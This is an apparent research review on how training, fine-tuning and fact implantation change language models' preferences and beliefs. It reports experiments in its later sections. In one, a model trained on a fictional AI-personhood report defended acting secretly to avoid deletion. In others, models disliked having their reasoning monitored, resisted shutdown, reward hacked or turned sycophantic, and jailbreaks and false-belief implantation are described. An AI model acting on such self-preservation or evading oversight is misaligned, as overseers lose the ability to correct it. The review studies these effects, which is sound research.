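To see how a model's preferences change during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use checkpoints to track which values a model expresses, how easily it gives in to users, or how its internal activations are organised. No published study appears to have counted preference cycles at successive checkpoints, which would be the best way to distinguish reset, carry-over and unification.

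### Value drift and loss of coherence

Most of these studies measure value drift, a change in which values a model expresses, which is easy to confuse with a loss of coherence. Suppose the stone buyer prefers jadeite to nephrite, nephrite to agate, and jadeite to agate. If further training reverses all three choices, the buyer's preferences are completely different but still don't form a cycle. If training changes only the last choice, to agate over jadeite, the buyer's preferences have drifted a third as far but now form a cycle.

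Fine-tuning can give a model the intended preference and still leave cycles. Buchanan and Foster, whose tests used investment portfolios, also trained models towards a chosen value of a preference parameter, using two different training objectives. Both models came very close to the target of 0.0045, but one had a transitivity score of 0.999 and the other 0.958, with five of 120 triples forming cycles. The difference is modest and is between two separately trained models, but measuring only the parameter would not have revealed it.

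*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that many models switch between several rankings. The average preference of such a model can also change without any new ranking appearing. Suppose the buyer ranks jadeite first in 70% of conversations and agate first in the other 30%, and training swaps the two percentages. Its average preference reverses, but it still has the same two rankings and is no more or less consistent than before.

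### When models acquire the values they express

A language model first learns to predict text during pretraining. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation, which trains it on comparisons between better and worse answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model's values change during these two later stages.

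They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to each checkpoint and collected five answers to every question. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the position in question, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging the judgments gives a probability v(s) for each stance s on each topic, from which the researchers calculate two measures:

drift magnitude = v(s) at the end of a stage − v(s) at its start

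drift time = steps until v(s) comes close to its highest or lowest value ÷ all steps in the stage

When Llama-3 3B went through SFT on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, meaning that the model made almost the whole change (to within the 95% confidence interval) in the first 9% of the steps. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer and raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models were picking up the stances in their data. On the relevant topics, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

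Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference optimisation, using two popular datasets, and concluded that this stage rarely changes a model's values, although their figures are a little less uniform. No stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13, but one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had moved the model on immigration.

The researchers suspected that the changes were small because the better and worse answers in each pair of the datasets usually differed in style but not in stance. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they rewarded the supporting answers using DPO, a common method that trains directly on such pairs, support for immigration rose by 0.53. When they rewarded the opposing answers, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, which penalises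 departures from the starting model, changed almost nothing in either direction.

The data may also explain why DPO had a larger effect on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published every training stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gave it nearly 44,000 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO, and the ranking changed little during the reinforcement learning that followed. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), many of OLMo-3's DPO pairs match an answer from a large model with one from a model about fifty times smaller, so the two answers probably differ in more than style. The same study found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. The claim that SFT sets a model's values therefore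 holds for some common datasets, but not in general.

None of these results shows whether the models became more or less coherent. A model that supports immigration in half its answers may answer each question the same way every time, or its answer to the same question may vary. The OLMo-3 study fits a score to each value, but such scores can be fitted to any set of choices, including incoherent ones.

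The OLMo-3 study also found that many of the 265 values rose and fell together because they were related to how readily a model refuses requests. A model that refused more often would appear to care more about age-appropriateness, trauma and intellectual property. A change in this one habit could therefore look like evidence for the unification hypothesis even if the model has no principle that settles conflicts between the values.

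### What is left of an earlier preference

If later training can reverse a preference, does anything of the old one remain? Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. Models went through SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or by both in either order. The main measure is the agreement score:

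agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. On questions covered in training, all five paths made models more one-sided than their training data. Training on data from people who disagree can therefore produce a model that is more uniform than they are, though always siding with one group isn't the same as having coherent preferences. Letting the models reason before answering kept their scores closer to the proportions in the data.

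One experiment used 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, to test how well further training could remove a preference. A second round of SFT could bring every version to 0.5 with data in which each party supplied 40% to 60% of the answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers could make certain models neutral.

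Liu and colleagues then compared models that had the same preference at the end of training but different preferences after the first stage. They tried to push each model towards the other party. Of the answers that had originally matched the model's favoured party, they recorded the share that switched to the other party's answer, called the flip rate. The table shows three of their five interventions. The prompt told the model to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Scaling back reduced the change that the last training stage had made to the model's weights. Retraining fine-tuned the model on the other party's answers.

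| After first stage | At the end | Prompt (two stages) | Scaling back (two stages) | Retraining (two stages) | Retraining (three stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Neutral | Democratic | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Republican | Democratic | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Republican | Republican | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Neutral | Republican | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
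| Democratic | Republican | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Models that started out neutral were the easiest to flip with a prompt. Models whose preference had been reversed resisted the prompt well, but they were much easier to turn back by changing their weights.

The scaling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing all of the last stage's change would restore the earlier model. Retraining is a better test, since it doesn't use the earlier weights. After three stages, retraining flipped 83% of the answers of models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, but only 28% for models that had been Democratic throughout. A less firm Democratic preference in the reversed models doesn't seem to explain this gap. Such a difference is possible, because the "Democratic" group includes every score above 0.6, but it should also have made the reversed models easier to sway with the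 prompt, and they were swayed less.

So training can reverse a model's expressed preferences and still leave something behind that makes the old ones easier to restore. This is evidence against the idea that each new round of training erases the effects of the last. It is much weaker evidence against the reset hypothesis, because the models answered questions about the same issues throughout and so didn't have to revise their concepts. Also, a leaning towards one party, which is what survived, could persist even if a model's preferences became less coherent. For example, the stone buyer might still lean towards jadeite after learning to distinguish ten kinds of it, even if its choices among the ten contained many cycles.

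### Changing patterns behind a steady average

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) contains the most detailed record of one behaviour across training. It covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is one model's path from early pretraining to release. Sycophancy here means giving in to a user who offers an opinion or an objection but no new evidence. It is a kind of inconsistency between answers to the same question rather than among preferences.

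Each test begins with a short story about something the narrator did. The researchers insert an answer, either "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model answers again. Capitulation is how much more likely the model is to drop the inserted answer after disagreement than after a neutral remark. This control matters because, at the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B dropped 46% of the inserted answers even after a neutral remark.

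Capitulation in OLMo-3 7B rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when its developers added instruction-like data late in pretraining. Across the lineages, later training raised capitulation in some models and lowered it in others.

Huang and Cai also recorded how much each checkpoint gave way on each of 240 stories, which they call its item map. They then tested how well one checkpoint's map predicts another's:

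I = 1 − (prediction error using the map) ÷ (prediction error without it)

Both predictions use the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. If the map reduces the error from 100 to 15, I is 0.85. A value near zero means that knowing where one checkpoint gave way barely helps predict where the other will.

During pretraining, the typical I for neighbouring checkpoints ranged from 0.01 to 0.13 in the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, so a model could give way about as often at one checkpoint as at the next, but on different stories. The pattern settled during post-training. For the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B, the SFT checkpoint predicted the final map with an I of 0.53, and the DPO checkpoint with 0.92. For the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, the figures were 0.89 and 0.91. Reinforcement learning after DPO usually changed the map little.

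Some models didn't follow this sequence. K2-Horizon 3.7B already had a fairly stable map late in pretraining, with a typical I of 0.60 between neighbours, but that map predicted little about the released model. OLMo-2 32B formed most of its final pattern during reinforcement learning.

The same turnover could happen while the cycle rate stays steady. With 30 options there are 4,060 triples, so a cycle rate of 5% means about 203 cycles. Two checkpoints with 203 cycles each might share all of them, or only about ten if the cycles fell at random each time. A study of coherence during training should therefore record which triples form cycles as well as how many do.

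The pretraining results don't establish a series of resets, because these models had not yet settled into a pattern that a revision could destroy. The later stability doesn't establish carry-over either. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining and probably changes a model's picture of the world less, so the pattern may have lasted because nothing seriously disturbed it. Huang and Cai also note that data, training methods and duration change together, which prevents them from isolating a cause.

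A comparison of models with a shared origin shows that a world model leaves much of a model's behavior undetermined. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. In a story whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, a user's disagreement raised the probability of dropping the inserted answer from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

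### Phases of representational change in pretraining

A model's world model probably changes most during pretraining. There is evidence that its internal representations change in phases, even though its prediction error falls fairly steadily. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many independent directions a model's activations effectively use. They called the measure RankMe:

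RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation in activations that lies along direction i. If the variation is spread evenly over four directions, RankMe is 4. If 97% of it lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three, RankMe is about 1.2.

In the OLMo and Pythia models, Li and colleagues found that activations change in three phases during training. They first collapse onto a few directions, and the model tends to produce repetitive text. They then spread across two to three times as many directions, while the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data. Finally, the variation concentrates along the most important directions again, and the model gets better at using long passages of context. SFT and DPO later expand the activations again, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers compresses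 them.

The reset hypothesis would predict jumps in the cycle rate at phase boundaries if each phase brought a conceptual revision. But a change in geometry doesn't have to involve new concepts, and a model may acquire new concepts without losing its earlier machinery. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows OLMo-2 keeping an old mechanism as it adds new ones, in a task where it labels items by following examples in its prompt. At every checkpoint tested, the model can copy a label that appears more than once. Between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens of training text, the 1-billion-parameter version also begins to withhold a label when none repeats. The ability to find a label by the item's class appears last, and only in the 7-billion-parameter version.

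Other mechanisms seem to be less stable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked how much OLMo-2 1B reuses the same components across different examples of a task. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then dropped sharply, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. During the last part of pretraining, it rose on one task and fell on another. The model performed near chance on several tasks for most of this time, so it is hard to tell how much the changes affected its behaviour.

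The OLMo checkpoints are public, so a researcher could count preference cycles before and after these changes. The main difficulty is that early checkpoints can't answer questions reliably. Their choices would be close to random, so the cycle rate would fall as the model learned to answer, whether or not its values were becoming more consistent. Huang and Cai, who faced a similar problem, read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly and flagged checkpoints that failed a set of questions with known answers. A study of cycles could do the same and include factual comparisons, such as "which city is larger?", to separate general confusion from conflicts between values.

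### When training one preference changes others

Steele and Stefánsson's film example suggests that it can be hard to predict which beliefs a new concept will affect. Similarly, it can be hard to predict which preferences fine-tuning will affect, even when the training data covers only one value or taste.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to encourage one of 15 values at a time. Training for creativity also brought out innovation, and training for justice brought out fairness. Less predictably, models trained for creativity refused fewer harmful requests than models trained for deception or violence, and every value made the models more inclined to validate the user.

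These results come mostly from models that were also instructed to express the value. In the Instruct version of Mistral, the desired value appeared in an average of 2.8% of responses at first. Training alone raised this to 4.5%, the instruction alone to 42.9%, and both together to 48.8%. Much of the spillover may therefore come from the instruction. A model told to be creative may show innovation because the two ideas overlap, which would suggest connected values rather than incoherence.

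A preference can also affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used DPO to give copies of Qwen3-8B a favourite word, such as "grapefruit". They use "value" to mean the model's internal estimate of how likely it is to succeed, not moral value. After training, this estimate was highest for the favourite word in 36% of trials, up from 21%, which is about chance. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments when asked to use the favourite word in naming parts of a program. Artificially raising the internal estimate had the same effect. Liu and colleagues report that small models even picked up some of a larger model's political or religious leaning from training on its answers to school mathematics problems.

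In one experiment, a change in values came with a clear loss of consistency. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using fewer than 100 examples for each. Terry then asked the models to rate their support for political positions from 0 to 9.

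The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions. The trained models spread their ratings much more widely, and some of their answers changed a lot. For example, the original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both trained models sometimes gave it a 1. When Terry asked the Southern model why it had given a 1, it sometimes defended the rating, sometimes replied that it had meant 9, and sometimes gave a reason for the opposite view, such as "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The original model almost always explained its ratings coherently.

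The coastal and Southern models gave similar political answers, so the particular teams can't explain most of the change. The training may have taught both models to express opinions, which the original model tended to avoid. It may also have damaged them more generally, since some of their explanations were nonsense. Terry's results show that value drift and inconsistency can arise together, but not that one caused the other. Each political question stood alone, so the results also don't show how the models would have ranked a list of options.

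### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train for consistency directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried to make models ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. These might include a user's remark that they like answer A, or a jailbreak (text designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request).

The simpler method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), records the model's answer to a plain prompt, then adds irrelevant text to the prompt and trains the model to give the same answer. A second method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model so that its internal activations on the altered prompt match those on the plain one.

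Both methods made models less sycophantic without lowering their scores on a test of academic knowledge. BCT worked better against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found a problem with BCT. Because it trains the model to reproduce an answer that doesn't mention the irrelevant cue, the model may learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. Suppose a model picks a particular wrong answer 5% of the time normally and 40% of the time when the user suggests it. Each response to the altered prompt earns the reward:

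reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

T is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Following the suggestion therefore earns a reward of −0.21, and ignoring it earns +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the two rates converge. The model can still mention the suggestion in its reasoning.

The researchers trained two models on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. For Llama 3.1 8B, BCT and rate matching reduced the influence of the new cues by similar amounts. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, rate matching helped, but BCT gave no overall improvement because it made the model more susceptible to one of the new cues. Rate matching also left the models largely willing to mention the new cues.

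A model can be consistent in this way without having coherent preferences. Suppose the stone buyer has a preference cycle and also tends to choose whatever stone the dealer recommends. BCT would train it to choose as it does without the recommendations, and those choices form the cycle. The buyer would be harder to influence, but a dealer could still money-pump it just as easily. A version of BCT that trained the model to make the same choice when the two options swap places could reduce position bias and the cycles it causes. Removing cycles between the underlying values would require training on three or more related choices at once.

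Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Imran and colleagues report whether the gains survived further training. In the studies of value drift, a second round of SFT removed earlier preferences more easily than DPO did. Whether resistance to irrelevant cues lasts might also depend on the type of later training, but nobody has shown this.

Consistency training would be fairly easy to repeat after a model's concepts change. Irpan and colleagues point out that fixed training examples go out of date when developers change their guidelines or build a more capable model, whereas BCT generates new target answers from the current model each time. A buyer that had learned to distinguish jadeite from nephrite would supply target answers that use the distinction. But if learning it had also made the buyer's preferences cyclic, BCT would train the buyer to repeat the cycle whatever the dealer said.

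## Experiments that teach a model new facts

Checkpoints record whatever changes training produces, but researchers can also teach a chosen fact to a finished model and see what else changes. They usually pick a false fact, because the model can't have learned it anywhere else. These experiments come closest to revising a model's world model on purpose, although researchers run most of them to update a model's knowledge or test its safety.

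### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all treat the same claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used it to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. The description includes supporting evidence and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much undetermined. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square doesn't determine whether the year would have a different length or something else would keep it the same.

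A language model then lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks. For each type, it comes up with ideas for specific documents, writes them and revises each one. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker in front of every synthetic document. They then train the model to predict all the text except the marker. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

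Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More varied documents made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but made it much better at applying the fact elsewhere. A model trained on paraphrases of one description could repeat the fact without connecting it to much else.

### How deeply a model believes a fact

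Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth in three ways. They test generality with tasks that depend on the fact but don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, explaining the safety rules of a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. They test robustness by telling the model that its recent training contained a falsehood, asking it to find the errors in a text that states the fact, or having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones.

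Synthetic documents did well on all three measures unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge. Editing the weights directly with AlphaEdit did badly. AlphaEdit changes what a model associates with a subject, so that "the capital of France" might lead to "Rome". The researchers split each description into single-sentence claims and edited them in one by one. The edited model often picked up one aspect or consequence of the fact but not a connected belief, and editing in more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

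How successfully training implanted a false fact depended mainly on how plausible the fact was to the original model. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation on most measures. One of the most plausible claims was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Even probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods missed claims of this kind.

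The false inverse-cube law of gravity was at the other end. The model used the law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model had acquired the new belief without giving up the old one, and which one it used depended on the question.

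Conflicting beliefs like these can produce cyclic preferences even in an agent that cares only about money. Suppose the stone buyer knows that agate sells for $150 a block and soapstone for $120. It used to think nephrite sold for $100 and has half-learned that the price is now $200. If it uses the new price when comparing nephrite with agate, it prefers nephrite. It prefers agate to soapstone. But if it uses the old price when comparing soapstone with nephrite, it prefers soapstone, which completes a cycle. Its values never changed, and it would choose consistently if it always used the same price for nephrite.

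### Side effects on other knowledge

The carry-over hypothesis predicts that knowledge unrelated to the new fact will not change. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, provide some evidence for this and some against. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a model's activations are leading towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about one false fact, these words rarely appeared for that fact but still appeared for other false facts, so the training had not made the models accept false claims in general.

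But when the same kind of training used documents about a single false fact, models lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on general knowledge and mathematics held up. The researchers tested this by having models complete a sentence saying whether something was "real" or "fictional". They compared the probability of "real" for 24 real entities with that for 24 fictional ones, which included famous inventions such as Hogwarts and names made up for the test.

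A researcher who found more preference cycles after implanting a fact would therefore need to rule out general damage. One way is to train another copy of the model on synthetic documents about a true fact it already knows. If cycles became equally common in that copy, the new fact wouldn't be the cause.

### Edits that spread too little or too far

The problem of incomplete updates is older than synthetic document fine-tuning. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems in getting language models to revise their beliefs rationally. One is that a new fact often doesn't determine which other beliefs should change. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Another, "coherence at all cost", is that working out every consequence takes effort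 that an agent could use for its other goals.

To measure how far edits spread, Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on sentences about a hypothetical world. Some facts in this world make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects what job they probably have. A Bayesian model of the same data gives the correct probability for each job:

P(job) = Σ P(job | school) · P(school)

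Suppose 70% of the graduates of school A become architects, but only 10% of the graduates of school B. If the model assigns a 95% probability to Arthur having gone to A and 5% to B, its probability that he is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.67. If an edit swaps the probabilities of the two schools, this should fall to 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.13.

The edits themselves worked every time. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as the person's job, the model was right only 1% of the time. Before the edits, it had been right about these dependent facts 97% of the time.

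The model had only 83 million parameters, and each edit trained it on a single fact, without the varied documents that help a belief spread. It was also incoherent before the edits. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but the model's average error was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 afterwards. Someone who measured only the edited model could easily have blamed the editing for its incoherence.

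Edits to larger models can also spread too far. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. It arranged facts in hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific facts, and compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method, which tries to remove old knowledge. Editing often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to change related facts that should have changed.

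They also introduced a conflict rate, the share of questions on which a model supports contradictory statements after an update. A model might say in one context that Paris is the capital of Germany and in another that it is the capital of France. The table shows how often three problems appeared among the failures on open-ended questions. A failure could involve more than one problem.

| Problem | Editing | Unlearning |
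|---|---|---|
| Related facts changed by mistake | 35% | 15% |
| New contradictions | 30% | 12% |
| Old knowledge remained | 20% | 35% |

Luo and colleagues asked about each relation in both directions, for example "What is Paris the capital of?" and "What is the capital of France?" As the number of training examples grew, answers in the edited direction stopped improving or got worse, while answers in the other direction still reflected the old fact.

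Root concepts were also harder to update than leaf facts, and their accuracy levelled off sooner. If this holds for real conceptual revisions, changes to an agent's most central concepts would be the most likely to leave it with a mixture of old and new beliefs, so a reset would be more likely after deep revisions than after shallow ones. However, these edits changed facts about broad concepts and didn't replace the concepts themselves.

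### A model taught that some AI systems are moral persons

Most implanted facts have little to do with values, but in mid-2026 a researcher chose one that bears on them. The experiment taught Qwen3-32B about a fictional report from 2027, in which an expert body called the Machine Cognition Consortium assesses 14 advanced AI systems. The experts conclude that 11 are moral persons, whose interests create obligations for the people who use them. All 14 are "long-horizon" systems, which work for long periods and have a lasting memory.

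This fact could change a model's choices without changing its values. A model that already cared about moral persons would only have to count some AI systems as moral persons, much as a buyer who values jade has to decide whether nephrite counts as jade. Training might instead make the model value AI welfare more for its own sake. The researcher pointed out that behaviour alone may not distinguish the two.

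The researcher trained the model three times over on 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each. Several tests from *Believe It or Not* were then used to measure belief, comparing the report with a version in which the same experts reached the opposite conclusion. The trained model strongly favoured the report, and so did the original model when its prompt described the report.

The next test used 50 questions about a conflict between an AI system and its user. The system had taken the user's money and argued that it deserved payment for degrading work. The original model almost never sided with the system. The trained model sided with it in 38% of its answers, and the original model with the report in its prompt sided with it much more often than the trained model did.

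The researcher then used an automated auditing tool, in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test and another model scores the result. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model behaved very differently from the original. It claimed to be a moral person, although it wasn't one of the systems in the report, and it defended acting secretly to avoid deletion. Some of its bad scores, however, were for citing an organisation that doesn't exist.

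Five other scenarios, most set in a workplace, also put human and AI interests in conflict. In one, the model had to give a scarce resource to either a person or an AI system with a comparable need. The trained and original models behaved similarly in all five. In a separate scenario, the trained model did worse mostly because it invented the results of actions it hadn't taken, which had little to do with AI welfare.

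These results are preliminary. The trained model went through each scenario only five times, and some of the original model's runs failed, which often left four for comparison. The researcher ran out of time and money before auditing the original model with the report in its prompt. That comparison would have helped show whether the workplace scenarios were insensitive to the belief or whether the trained model had failed to use it.

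### Inconsistent preferences or a failure to recall

Poor recall of the report, rather than inconsistency, may explain why the model's answers seemed to show concern for AI systems in some conversations but not in the workplace scenarios. The model seldom mentioned the report unless the conversation contained a reminder, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". Many of the belief tests contained that phrase, which may have made the belief look more general than it was. Poor recall would also explain why putting the report in the prompt had a larger effect than training on the 50 questions, since the model then doesn't have to remember it.

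A model could also recall the report every time, have perfectly coherent preferences, and still behave this way. Suppose training raises the weight the model gives to an AI system's interests from 0 to 3, while it gives a weight of 10 to following its employer's rules. In an interview about AI welfare, no rule is at stake, so the change shows up in the model's answers. In a workplace where helping the AI system would break a rule, the model still follows the rule, because 10 is more than 3. A single utility function then describes both results, although this explanation works less well for the scarce resource, where no rule favoured the person.

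An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a reminder, such as the date, to the workplace scenarios without repeating the experts' conclusion. If the model's choices shifted, poor recall would probably explain its earlier choices. If they didn't, even though the model mentioned the report in its reasoning, the researcher could vary how much was at stake for the AI system. A model with a stable weight of 3 should change its choice once the stakes for the system were high enough. A model with inconsistent preferences might help the system when little was at stake but refuse when more was.

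Poor recall can cost an agent as much money as inconsistent values can. A dealer could exploit it as easily as position bias, by including a reminder of a price change in some offers and leaving it out of others. Better memory would fix a recall failure without changing the agent's values, but it would not resolve a real conflict between those values.

*Consciousness Cluster* (Chua et al., 2026) trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the trained models disliked having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about being shut down, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. None of these preferences appeared in the training data. The models stayed cooperative on practical tasks, and the effect was smaller in two open-weight models than in GPT-4.1.

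In a comment on *Consciousness Cluster*, a reader argued that nearly all of these preferences follow from one implied belief. Many people think that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, and a being that deserves it can claim autonomy, privacy and a right to continue existing. If the reader is right, the new preferences share a common principle, as the unification hypothesis predicts. But the model could also have picked up the whole group from stories about conscious machines, without learning that principle.

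### False answers and coherent stories

Teaching a model a false fact can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the fact. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied whether this depends on how much the model believes what it learns. They first asked a model for wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, had it make them more wrong up to three times, and sorted the results into five levels. For example, a mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

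They then trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on the different levels and asked them unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive attitudes. The more the original model had disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned the copy trained on them became. For mathematics, 4% of responses were misaligned at the mildest level and over 60% at the most extreme. The copies' general abilities hardly declined, and none of the training answers was harmful in itself.

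The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still preferred the true answer when they had to choose from a list. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this kind of disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. It is a conflict between a model's written answers and the beliefs that other measures indicate, so it differs from a cycle among preferences.

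The second half of the study is closer to an ordinary knowledge update, because it changes one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and made three datasets for each. All three used the same kinds of questions, many of which involved the fact only indirectly, such as whether a phone plan that includes EU roaming will work on a trip from London to Paris.

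The datasets differed in the instructions the model had received when it wrote the answers:

- For the true dataset, the instructions described what really happened.
- For the "instructed-false" dataset, they told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, based on a specific false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- For the "immersive-false" dataset, they described a world in which the false claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

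The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from questions and answers. They then used a probe to measure how far the true fact still outranked the false one inside the model:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated text

If true statements about the referendum score 2.0 on average, false ones score 0.5 and the spread is 0.5, the surviving belief is 3. If training changes the averages to 1.0 and 1.5 and the spread stays the same, the surviving belief falls to −1, which means the false version has replaced the true one.

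Every model trained on instructed-false answers asserted the false fact, but those with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. Across the 12 facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Immersive-false training led to less misalignment than instructed-false training for all 12 facts on the first set and for 11 on the second, with a tie on the remaining fact. It also pushed the surviving belief below zero in most cases. The difference was large for facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and very small for some recent news events.

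An update therefore seems more likely to replace the old belief when it comes with enough detail about what else would be true. Both the immersive instructions and the descriptions used for synthetic documents provide this detail. A learner that has to state a new claim without it may keep the old belief as well, as the stone buyer did when comparing nephrite at two different prices.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, a probe separated wrong answers from true ones less well as the training answers became more wrong, yet misalignment rose. In the experiment with single facts, misalignment rose when the probe separated the two better. Surviving belief, as the probe measures it, can't explain both results. The multiple-choice answers fit the explanation better.

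The two kinds of false answer may also differ in ways unrelated to belief. A model told to answer incorrectly may write in a slightly different style from one given a coherent story, and training could pass that style on. When the researchers looked for traces of character traits in the data for seven of the facts, the instructed-false answers showed more signs of sycophancy for all seven. The researchers say they can't tell whether this reflects their instructions or the misalignment that followed. They also trained only on questions and answers, so it isn't clear whether a false fact taught through synthetic documents would have the same effects.

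### Old associations beneath a new belief

A model can pass tests of a new belief while an older association still shapes what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) demonstrated this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. Models that learn to reward hack in training can also become misaligned in other ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being a bad actor. Telling the model during training that the exploits are acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment.

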